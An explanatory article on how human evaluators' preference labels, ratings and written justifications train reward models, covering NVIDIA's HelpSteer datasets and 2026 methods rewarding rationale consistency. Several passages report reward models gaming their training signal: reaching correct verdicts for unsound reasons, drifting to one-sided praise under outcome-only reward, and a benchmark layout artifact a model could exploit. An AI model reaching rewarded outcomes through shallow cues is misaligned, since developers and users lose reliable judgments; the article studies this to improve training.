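# Written Rationale and Structured Feedback in Human Evaluation of Language Model Outputs

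## What evaluators record when they judge a model's answer

In human evaluation of language models, people judge the text a model produces. Developers use the judgments to measure how good a model is and to train later versions. The simplest record of a judgment is a click on the better of two answers. Many projects ask for more, such as a sentence explaining why one answer is better or a mark on the words that are wrong. These additions take time and money to collect, and a project must decide which form to ask for and how to use the result.

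Papers also call evaluators annotators, labelers, raters or reviewers. An evaluator sees a request to the model, often with the conversation that led up to it, and one or two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which the evaluator talks with the model, picks between two answers, and can add notes or rate the whole conversation. Ordinary chatbot users usually record much less, for instance a thumbs up or down on one answer.

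### One answer, eight records

Take an invented case. A user asks for a summary of a news article about a bridge, in at most 50 words. According to the article, the bridge opened in 1932. Answer A has 71 words and gives the year as 1923. Answer B has 46 words and the right year, but leaves out what the bridge cost. An evaluator could make any of these records:

| Record | What it is | In this case |
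|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which of two answers is better, sometimes with a strength | B is much better than A |
| Rating | A score for one answer on its own | A: 2 out of 5 |
| Rationale | The reason for a judgment | "I chose B because A has the wrong year and runs 21 words over the limit." |
| Critique | A written assessment of faults and strengths | "A is clear and includes the cost, but the opening year is wrong and it is too long." |
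| Error span | The exact faulty stretch of text, here with a type and a severity | "1923"; factual error; major |
| Improvement feedback | What to change in the answer | "Change 1923 to 1932 and cut the sentence about the architect's childhood." |
| Edit | A corrected version | "The bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work, cost £2 million and replaced a ferry." |
| Criterion | One checkable statement that an answer should satisfy | "The summary has at most 50 words." (2 points) |

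A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points. Some datasets call the rationale a justification, including the one that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built at NVIDIA for *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Preference labels and ratings are easy to confuse because an evaluator may enter either as a number on a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a mapping from a single target to a value, for example from 1 to 10, and a comparison as an ordering of two targets. Researchers favor comparisons because they assume people find them easier to make than absolute scores. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information.

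The other records differ in what a reader can do with them. The rationale in the table explains a choice, but a reader who wanted to correct the answer would have to go back to the article for the right year. The improvement feedback gives the year. The edit makes a correction without explaining it, so someone comparing it with answer A can see that a sentence is gone but has to guess whether the evaluator removed it for length or for dullness. Error spans show exactly where a problem is, but they handle omissions badly, since answer B has no words to highlight where the cost should be. A criterion is unusual because it also applies to other answers, so the 50-word limit covers summaries the model has not written yet.

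### How a preference label trains a model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, evaluators rank answers. Second, the designers merge the rankings where several people judged the same answers. Third, they use the merged data to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Fourth, they use those scores to adjust the language model.

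A reward model is usually a converted language model. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe the usual conversion: take off the last layer and train what remains to output a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number that the reward model gives to answer y on request x. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

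−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score gap can serve as the probability that an evaluator picks the chosen answer. Suppose the evaluator chose B, and the reward model scores B one point above A. Then σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, using the natural logarithm. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, and a one-point lead for A gives 1.313. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have a stronger effect on the adjustment.

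The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, so the reward model learns which answer is better but not whether either is good. The data have the same limitation because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

After this training, the reward model takes the evaluator's place. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm compares each score with the average. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so the algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect.

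Two other methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability of each word given the words before it. The edit in the table could be used unchanged as one of these examples, while a preference label can at most identify which existing answer to imitate.

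### Reward models that write first

A score-only reward model outputs only a number for each answer, such as 1.7 for one and 0.4 for another. A generative reward model reads both answers, writes a critique of them, and then gives a verdict, A or B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, lists readability as an advantage of the generative approach, since a developer can look at the reasons behind each judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that writing the critique makes the model identify what matters for the request, which in the bridge case would include the word limit.

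Training algorithms still need a numerical score, which they can compute from the verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that a generative reward model assigns to each verdict. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "B" and 0.1 to "A", answer B scores −0.105 and answer A scores −2.303.

Ordinary training does not check whether the critique is sound. It usually relies on an outcome reward, which the model receives when its verdict matches the evaluator's label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *EnGRICH* that there are only two possible verdicts. A model will rarely reach the right solution to a mathematics problem by chance, but a reward model that guesses between A and B will be right half the time. A critique that praises B for its warm tone and overlooks the wrong year in A would receive the full reward,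 and training would then make similar critiques more common. The alternative is a process reward, which also depends on whether the reasons leading to the verdict are sound. This requires a standard of soundness, and human evaluators' rationales are an obvious source.

### The case for text

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that standard reinforcement learning gets a single bit per output, either a right-or-wrong reward or a preference label. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely to win. If one answer is 90% likely to win, the choice carries only 0.47 bits. Finer scales can carry more, up to three bits for a scale with eight points. But Lambert notes that early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale reduced them to a binary signal before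 training the reward model.

The number of bits in a label probably matters less than what they describe. Answer B differs from answer A in length, the year, the missing cost and nearly all its wording, and the label does not show which difference decided the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the chosen answer as often only slightly better, on some unstated dimension. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists what goes into the reward model's single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the evaluator's taste and the interface they used.

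With thousands of comparisons, a reward model can partly learn which properties evaluators prefer, because some pairs differ mainly in length and others mainly in accuracy. But when two properties go together in the data, the labels fit either explanation, and the model may learn the shallow one. Oprea and Bâra give longer and more polite answers as typical examples. In their test, ten language models trained on a public set of Anthropic's preference data all scored below 0.74 on a measure of how well they separate chosen from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the researchers supplied four computed properties alongside the text (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and similarity to the request). This suggests that the models had lacked fairly basic information when trained on labels alone, but it is indirect evidence at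 best for asking people to write reasons, since software computed the properties.

A few words of feedback can locate an error, name the constraint that an answer broke or suggest a fix, as Song and colleagues put it, and writing them takes less work than writing a complete demonstration. Song and colleagues note that training on one-bit labels has been remarkably successful, but they consider it inefficient. This matters most on tasks that the model cannot yet solve, where every attempt scores zero and the scores provide no information about what to try next.

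### The cost of text

Scheurer and colleagues timed their evaluators on summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing between two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average. Writing feedback on a summary took 182.5 seconds, about three times as long, and writing an ideal summary took only slightly longer, at 195.5 seconds. However, the feedback was on a third summary, which the evaluator first had to read, so adding a reason to a choice already made would take less than the difference between the first two times.

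Other measurements of the added time are far lower. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had evaluators highlight what they liked and disliked in two long answers and tick the reasons. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked people who were judging the relevance of web pages to paste in a short supporting excerpt. Experienced workers took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. The paper also cites an earlier study of film reviews in which marking reasons doubled the time. These differences most likely depend on how much reading and writing each task involves. A few highlights add little time to a careful choice that already takes seven minutes of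 reading, but writing a sentence about a short text can take longer than reading it.

Free comments also vary in form, which makes them hard to count. One evaluator will write "wrong year" and another will write a paragraph on why readers need to trust dates. To deal with this, CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot with free comments, sorted the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and gave later evaluators those reasons as checkboxes, with a text field for anything else. Checkboxes make reasons countable but may steer evaluators toward the reasons on the list.

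Written feedback such as "the opening year is wrong" is harder to use in training than a preference label, which goes directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. Scheurer and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning methods do not extend straightforwardly to free-form language. Someone has to choose how to convert the feedback into a training signal, for instance by having a model rewrite the answer according to the feedback and then training on the rewrite.

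### Who uses a written reason

Whoever checks an evaluator's work needs a reason specific enough to verify without repeating the whole task. A checker can verify "A gives 1923, the article has 1932" in seconds, but not "B is better written". Kutlu and colleagues found that judgments became more reliable when workers had to give an excerpt, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. They had expected this, reasoning that inventing a plausible reason for a random click takes about as much effort as doing the job. That was in 2020, before evaluators could get a plausible reason from a chatbot. More recently, *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments on how AI agents handle private information, used a language model to score every written reason for specificity. The researchers then reviewed the people with many flagged reasons by hand, and removed confirmed offenders along with all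 their work.

Checkers also compare evaluators with one another, often using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kappa suits labels better than reasons. In CH-Wang and colleagues' data, agreement on the better answer was moderate, at 0.47 on a related measure for larger groups, while agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. The researchers do not treat the low agreement on spans and reasons as error, because they had not asked evaluators to mark every fault, and one evaluator might well endorse what another had marked. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when evaluators are meant to represent the differing views of a population.

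Developers looking for faults read evaluators' reasons in bulk. A wrong year in one summary doesn't establish a pattern, but wrong years in a fifth of all summaries would be something to fix. To find such patterns, developers need evaluators to name faults in comparable terms and mark where they occur. Records of strengths are also useful because they help developers avoid losing qualities such as clear prose when they fix the faults.

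A training algorithm needs feedback in a form it can process many thousands of times, which means a label, a text to imitate, or a statement that a program or another model can check. Lambert warns that data that does not fit the existing training pipeline often goes stale and wastes money. Even feedback that fits may teach the wrong skill. Song and colleagues found that when a model simply practices revising its answers in response to comments, its second attempts improve but its first attempts hardly do. Users mostly want a good first answer, and no evaluator is present to comment when they ask for one, so the training method has to build the content of the feedback into the answers the model gives without help.

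## HelpSteer2-Preference: choices with written justifications

NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference on October 1, 2024. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, it was the first open dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing for general requests rather than a single task such as summarization. The earlier UltraFeedback dataset includes a short reason for every rating, but GPT-4 wrote both the ratings and the reasons. Because HelpSteer2-Preference has human labels and human reasons for the same answers, the researchers could test directly whether a reward model learns more from the reasons than from the labels.

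The requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. NVIDIA had already published ratings of the same answers as HelpSteer2. The page hosting both sets had more than 300,000 downloads by the time Wang and colleagues presented the work at a conference.

### How the evaluators chose

Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages evaluators, sent each pair of answers to three to five people, who worked independently. Each evaluator first rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked one of six preference strengths and justified the choice in a text box. The strengths run from −3, where the first answer is much better, to 3, where the second is much better. There is no zero because the researchers wanted evaluators to look closely at small differences and commit to a choice. The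 forced choice added information to the ratings, since evaluators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

Evaluators could also mark both answers as invalid if they were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm. The accompanying explanation gives the correct time, which is 5 am the next day, or 4 am during daylight saving time in San Francisco.

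For all other pairs, NVIDIA told evaluators to prioritize instruction following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Including a table counted as instruction following if the user had asked for one, but a helpful table the user hadn't requested counted only as formatting. Evaluators were supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer an answer that challenged a false premise in the question. The order of priorities also determined how strong the preference should be. Evaluators were to reserve "slightly better" for pairs that did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and to choose "much better" when one answer was correct and the other incorrect. If two answers were otherwise equal, they were to prefer the shorter one.

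Another example in the guidelines follows this order. A user asks for four actions that can increase oxygen emission, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. The first answer lists tree planting, algae, green spaces and indoor plants under d to g. The second uses capital letters and recommends exercise, on the theory that a body that consumes more oxygen also emits more. The justification calls the first answer much better. Its first point is that the second answer starts at the right letter but uses capitals instead of the lower case the user specified, which a checker could confirm at a glance. Its next points are the false claims about respiration and a complaint about coherence.

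Other examples are weaker. In one, two short answers describe the benefits of renewable energy, and the justification is that they take slightly different angles and that one could consider the first better for its additional information on the transition, which gives a developer little to use.

### What the evaluators wrote

NVIDIA gave evaluators little guidance on writing the justification, apart from asking them to refer to the answers as "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". The average justification has about four sentences and 483 characters. Just over half contain the word "because". Nearly all (98%) mention both answers, so evaluators mostly compared them.

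The researchers wanted every justification to contain a plain verdict that software could find. The verdict appeared only in the first sentence in 57.6% of cases, in both the first and last sentences in 27.5%, and only in the last in 7.3%. The remaining 7.6% had no verdict. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the answers, and others compared the answers on one aspect at a time. Some said the answers were equally good, which evaluators could not record on the scale because it required them to choose one.

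Wang and colleagues dropped the incomplete justifications, leaving 24,698, or 2.7 per pair. They had considered asking a language model to rewrite the incomplete ones, but it might have invented things. They had also considered automatically adding a verdict based on the evaluator's score, but the added sentence might have contradicted the rest of the justification.

To find out what people had written about, the researchers asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, whether each justification discussed a given topic. They also counted keywords, such as "accurate" and "missing" for correctness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, later counted keywords in the same dataset and got much higher figures:

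| Topic | Language model, 2024 | Keywords, 2024 | Keywords, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% | 17.1% |

In all three columns, evaluators often mentioned correctness and seldom mentioned complexity. The share for coherence varies so much with the method that it supports few conclusions.

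Wang and colleagues also used the language model to look for topics outside NVIDIA's five scales. Comments on style, such as how friendly or engaging an answer was, appeared in 5.9% of justifications. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user or matching the user's writing style, came up in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept evaluators focused on substance. That is a fair reading of what evaluators wrote, but a friendly tone may still have influenced their choices without being mentioned.

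### Agreement and what the filters removed

The researchers measured agreement on the preference scores with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa on the raw scores was 0.489, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

They then filtered the pairs in two steps. First, they kept only the three closest scores for each pair of answers and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Second, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 round to zero, which means no clear winner. Such pairs made up 22% of the remainder, and leaving them out of training raised kappa to 0.878. That left 7,118 pairs,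 6,766 of them for training.

Most of this increase comes from the procedure itself, since removing scores that disagree raises almost any measure of agreement. The better argument for filtering is that it improved the reward model. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread scores, their model's score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the scores for each pair, up to five, lowered it further to 92.3.

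Still, the researchers filtered only on the scores. This removes careless ratings, but also a 3 from an evaluator who noticed an error in the other answer that everyone else missed. The justifications could help tell the two apart, but the researchers did not use them for that. Filtering of this kind also removes the differences of opinion that Coyne wants to preserve.

### Training on the justifications

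RewardBench consists of 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model scores a point when it rates the better answer higher. The overall score is the average of four categories. Chat compares good answers with bad ones, and Chat-Hard compares great answers with good ones. Safety covers refusing unsafe requests. Reasoning compares correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming.

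All the models in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to justify a choice. Given a request, two answers and the question of which is better, the model was trained to imitate an evaluator's justification, rearranged so that the verdict came last and the reasons could influence it. Each pair of answers contributed up to three justifications. The researchers also added a copy of each example with the answers swapped, because the evaluators slightly favored the second answer (41.6% of pairs, against 36.5% for the first) and the model might have learned the same tendency.

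They then varied the setup, for instance by cutting the justification down to the verdict sentence or to a bare label ("Response 1" or "Response 2"). For comparison, they trained models that output only a score for each answer.

| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
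| The same, with one justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| The same, without swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Bare label | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Score, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Score, best version | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

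Training on the justifications raised Llama's score as a judge above the 84.0 it got without any of this training, but training on the label alone raised it 1.9 points more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one answer is better, and that this is more effective than relying on explanations people have written.

The training method may also be partly responsible. Only a few of the hundred or so words in a justification state the choice, so fine-tuning on justifications mostly teaches the model to write like an evaluator, while fine-tuning on labels alone teaches it only to choose.

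Most of the gap comes from the Reasoning category, where the model without justifications was six points ahead. On Chat-Hard, the model that wrote justifications was ahead by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues describe Chat-Hard as the category closest to their training data, and they suspect that reasons learned from general requests carry over poorly to mathematics and code. The human reasons may therefore have helped where they were relevant, but the evidence is thin. For each setup, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that scored best on RewardBench itself, so a difference of a point or two could easily be luck.

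Using as many as three justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, and almost all of the gain came from Chat-Hard. The researchers attribute the gain to the greater variety of reasoning that several evaluators give for the same verdict. The extra justifications also added much more training text, which might explain the gain on its own.

The score-only models did better still. One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that they have an easier task: they judge one answer at a time, while a model that reads two answers together has to assess both and then compare them. Another is that they can use the strength of the preference. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores it, so the researchers multiplied the loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

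−m log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

In the bridge example, the evaluator called answer B much better, so m is 3. A reward model that wrongly scores A one point higher then has a loss of 3.94 instead of 1.31, so the mistake has three times the influence on training. Weighting the loss this way raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7. Training on the helpfulness ratings first and the preferences afterwards raised it to 93.7. Finally, moving the model's parameters further in the direction preference training had moved them raised it to 94.1.

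In this experiment, a single digit from each evaluator was more useful for training the reward model than a paragraph. The scores were also enough to train a better language model. Reinforcement learning with the best score-only reward model raised Llama from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which another language model judges the responses.

Wang and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for a larger dataset, another subject or more structured instructions. They had only about 6,600 tasks, all general, and evaluators wrote their justifications in whatever form they liked. They also see a use for models that justify their choices when a person makes the final decision, because the explanation can help that person. These models are slower, since a justification can take hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), while a score takes about as much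 computation as generating one token.

The absolute scores are now outdated. In October 2024, 94.1 was the highest result among more than 140 reward models. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95, and Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench because it was saturated. They also noted that its correct mathematics answers were laid out differently from the incorrect ones, which a model could exploit. The comparison between labels and justifications remains more useful, since both used the same dataset and starting model.

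### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, addressed several of these limits. It has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as the 2024 set. About 46% of the pairs involve general requests, and the rest cover science and engineering, programming, and languages other than English. The answers come from 17 language models. More than 6,400 evaluators in 77 countries and regions took part, again with three to five for each pair. Scale AI supplied the evaluators for English-language requests, and Translated, a translation company, supplied the others. Evaluators of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and evaluators of code needed experience as software engineers. After similar filtering, weighted kappa was 0.890.

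The instructions for justifications became much stricter. Evaluators had to write one or two sentences, between 10 and 50 words, and open with a fixed phrase stating which answer is better and by how much. NVIDIA ruled out lists, vague statements, sentences such as "I think that" and text copied from a chatbot. The average justification shrank to 215 characters, less than half the earlier length. (In the same task, evaluators also wrote longer feedback on each answer separately, which NVIDIA published as its own dataset.)

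The fixed opening lets software always find the verdict. Getting people to be specific is harder, as two records from NVIDIA's dataset page, *HelpSteer 3*, show. In one, a user wants a program that reverses the words and letters of a sentence and then inserts each word's first letter between its letters. The second answer omits the insertion. Three evaluators preferred the first answer, with scores of −1, −3 and −2. One wrote that it was closer to the expected result, another that it was accurate and complete, and the third that the second answer had missed part of the requirement. None named the missing step, so a developer would have to read the code to find it.

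In the other, more useful record, a user asks for a one-symbol change to a program. The first answer returns the whole corrected program, while the second returns a single line. All three evaluators gave −2, and two of them named this difference.

The justifications also seem to depend on what evaluators were asked to look for. NVIDIA told evaluators of code to check whether it had enough explanatory comments. In the programming part of the dataset, 38.0% of justifications contain keywords about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general requests.

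### Models that write their own reasons

Wang and colleagues did not repeat the 2024 experiment on the larger dataset. They trained generative reward models, which end their analysis with a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking of the pair from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The training method was reinforcement learning, with this reward:

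R = −100 F − (|h₁ − g₁| + |h₂ − g₂| + |r − g|)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the model's helpfulness scores and r is its ranking, while g₁, g₂ and g are the corresponding values derived from the human evaluators. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluators gave the two bridge summaries 2 and 4 and ranked the pair 6. A model that scores them 3 and 4 and ranks the pair 5 is off by one on the first score and on the ranking, so it receives −2. A perfect match receives 0. Training compares eight of the model's analyses for each pair.

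This formula is an outcome reward, so it depends only on the numbers at the end of the analysis and doesn't include the human justifications. A later method, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), also rewards agreement with the human reasons in the HelpSteer3 justifications.

The researchers tested their models on two newer benchmarks. RM-Bench includes answers with very small errors, and JudgeBench requires choosing between correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. Trained on the whole dataset, the generative model scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, while a score-only model scored 78.5 and 68.9. Averaging the verdicts of 32 separate analyses raised the generative model's scores to 84.0 and 78.6.

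The two kinds of model had different starting points, so this result doesn't necessarily reverse the one from 2024. The generative model was built from one that NVIDIA had already trained to reason at length before answering. When the researchers started from the same Llama model as for the score-only version, the generative model scored only 72.5 and 53.4, and guessing would give about 50 on JudgeBench. Writing an analysis first seems to help only if the model can already reason well.

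A single judgment also took more than 100 times as much computation, which Wang and colleagues (2025) considered impractical for large-scale reinforcement learning. Even so, NVIDIA researchers soon used HelpSteer3 and other data to turn a much larger reasoning model into a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same approach.

It is unclear whether writing first is worthwhile, at least for small models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares four-billion-parameter reward models that answer immediately with ones that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning models were the better source of reward before any special training, but the worse one after it. A language model trained with the immediate-answer version peaked at 961 Elo points, a rating based on head-to-head contests, while one trained with the reasoning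 version peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

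## Human reasons as checklists for training reward models

When NVIDIA trained generative reward models on HelpSteer3, the reward depended only on the numbers at the end of each analysis. Three methods from 2026 also use the reasons the evaluators wrote. In these methods, the reward model writes its own critique, another language model compares it with the human reasons, and the reward is higher when the two match more closely. None of the three trains the reward model to copy the evaluators' text, which worked less well than plain labels in NVIDIA's 2024 experiment.

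### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All three methods address the weakness of outcome reward already described, that a reward model choosing between only two verdicts can often be right without a good reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the example of a user who asks about the main causes of the French Revolution. According to the human critique, answer B is historically inaccurate because it attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The reward model wrote that both answers were factually correct and rightly chose answer A, but only for its better structure.

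The Alibaba researchers measured how often this happens by having several models judge pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 validation set. When a verdict agreed with the human label, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the model's critique with the human one. Among these correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for a seven-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models hardly ever reached the right answer through an invalid solution.

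A critique counts as "flawed" here if it had too little in common with the main arguments in the human critique. The percentages therefore include any sound critiques that made different arguments from the evaluator's. Gemini also graded its own critiques, which may have made its figure look better than it should.

Training on outcome reward alone can make critiques worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Alibaba's Qwen team compared the individual reasons a reward model gave before and after such training. The share with praise for one answer but no comparison with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Yet the model received nearly the same outcome reward during training as one that the team also rewarded for its reasons. The researchers suggest that careful checking has little effect on a right-or-wrong reward, so training favors easier cues.

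The Qwen team calls this problem, a right verdict reached for the wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". In AI safety the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide goals of its own, and the experiment offers no evidence of that.

### From a rationale to a list of reasons

Before comparing a model's reasons with a person's, the Qwen team converted the human rationales to a common form. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, 250 from each of its four domains, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each pair with the request and the evaluators' comments. GPT-5 split the comments into atomic reasons, each making one specific claim that can be checked against the answers. It merged duplicates and dropped general remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The team also told it to keep only faults and ignore conflicting statements, which removed praise and open disagreements.

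The researchers kept pairs with three to seven atomic reasons, averaging 4.4. They checked 93 cases by hand and found the lists faithful to what people had written.

Next, a model judges the same pair. Before giving its verdict, it lists five reasons, starting with the most important. A second language model scores how fully each of these covers each human reason, from 0 if the point is absent, contradicted or vague, to 1 if it is complete. The last step is to match the two lists one to one, choosing the matches that give the highest total. Without the one-to-one rule, a single broad reason could earn credit for several human ones. Rationale consistency (RC) is the total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all N pairs of answers:

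RC = (1/N) Σ (S_k / n_k)

Here S_k is the total for pair k and n_k is the number of human reasons for it.

One of the researchers' examples shows how two models can give the same verdict and get very different scores. A user asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three, under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The human label prefers B. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose B as well, but they found different reasons:

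| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an ad | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

So o3 scores 75% and o3-mini scores 0%. One of o3-mini's reasons was that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", while A doesn't mention the limit. It relied on B's heading instead of counting the characters. It also praised B's emoji and clearly labeled options.

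The Qwen team tested 19 models this way. The accuracy of o3-mini's verdicts was close to o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The models ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative writing with reasons from different evaluators, and their scores barely changed when another language model did the matching.

The best models reached only about 0.4 consistency, which the researchers consider a sign of substantial room for improvement. The amount of room is hard to judge without a human comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement between people on exact spans and reasons, so a second careful evaluator might also score far below 1.

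### Rewarding reasons that match

For training, the Qwen team converted all the HelpSteer3 rationales into lists and used them to calculate this reward:

R = average precision × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Average precision, a measure from information retrieval, depends on how many human reasons the model finds and how high it ranks them. Each match is scored by the share of the model's reasons up to that point that have matched. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the first and second had matched instead, it would have been (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50.

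Multiplying by the outcome gives a wrong verdict no reward, however good the reasons. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that did not follow from its own reasoning.

To isolate the effect of the human reasons, they trained each starting model twice, changing only the reward:

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
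| Qwen3-14B | Outcome and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench gains are more convincing because JudgeBench tests correctness, so a model couldn't have achieved them just by learning to sound like a HelpSteer3 evaluator.

The reasons also improved. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 25% before training to 37%, whereas outcome reward alone lowered it to 21%. One-sided praise, which had grown to 61.97% of reasons under outcome reward, fell to 0.05%. But on creative writing, which was not in the training data, consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Outcome reward lowered it to 16.8%, so the main benefit outside the training domain was preventing a decline.

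The researchers then used each kind of reward model to train a language model and tested the results on a newer version of Arena Hard. The language model's creative writing score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the outcome-only reward model and to 69.1% with the one trained on reasons. On the benchmark's other difficult requests, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, respectively, with overlapping margins of error. The Qwen team attributes the larger gain in creative writing to constraints in the requests, such as required elements and strict word limits. A reward model that has learned to check these constraints is less likely to reward responses that violate them.

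These results are much more favorable to written reasons than NVIDIA's 2024 results. In the earlier experiment, the model had to reproduce each justification word for word, including anything vague or peculiar to one evaluator. In the newer one, GPT-5 removed the vague parts, and the model could put the reasons in its own words. The experiments also used different starting models, data and training algorithms, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement is due to the checklist.

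### Predicting the reward where nobody wrote a reason

Most preference datasets contain only labels, and human critiques are expensive to collect. The Qwen team argues that asking evaluators to list their reasons would add no real burden, but this is true only if they already write reasons. The team still names the need for human text as the main limitation of its method. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduces RM-NLHF, a method that is meant to get more use out of a limited number of critiques.

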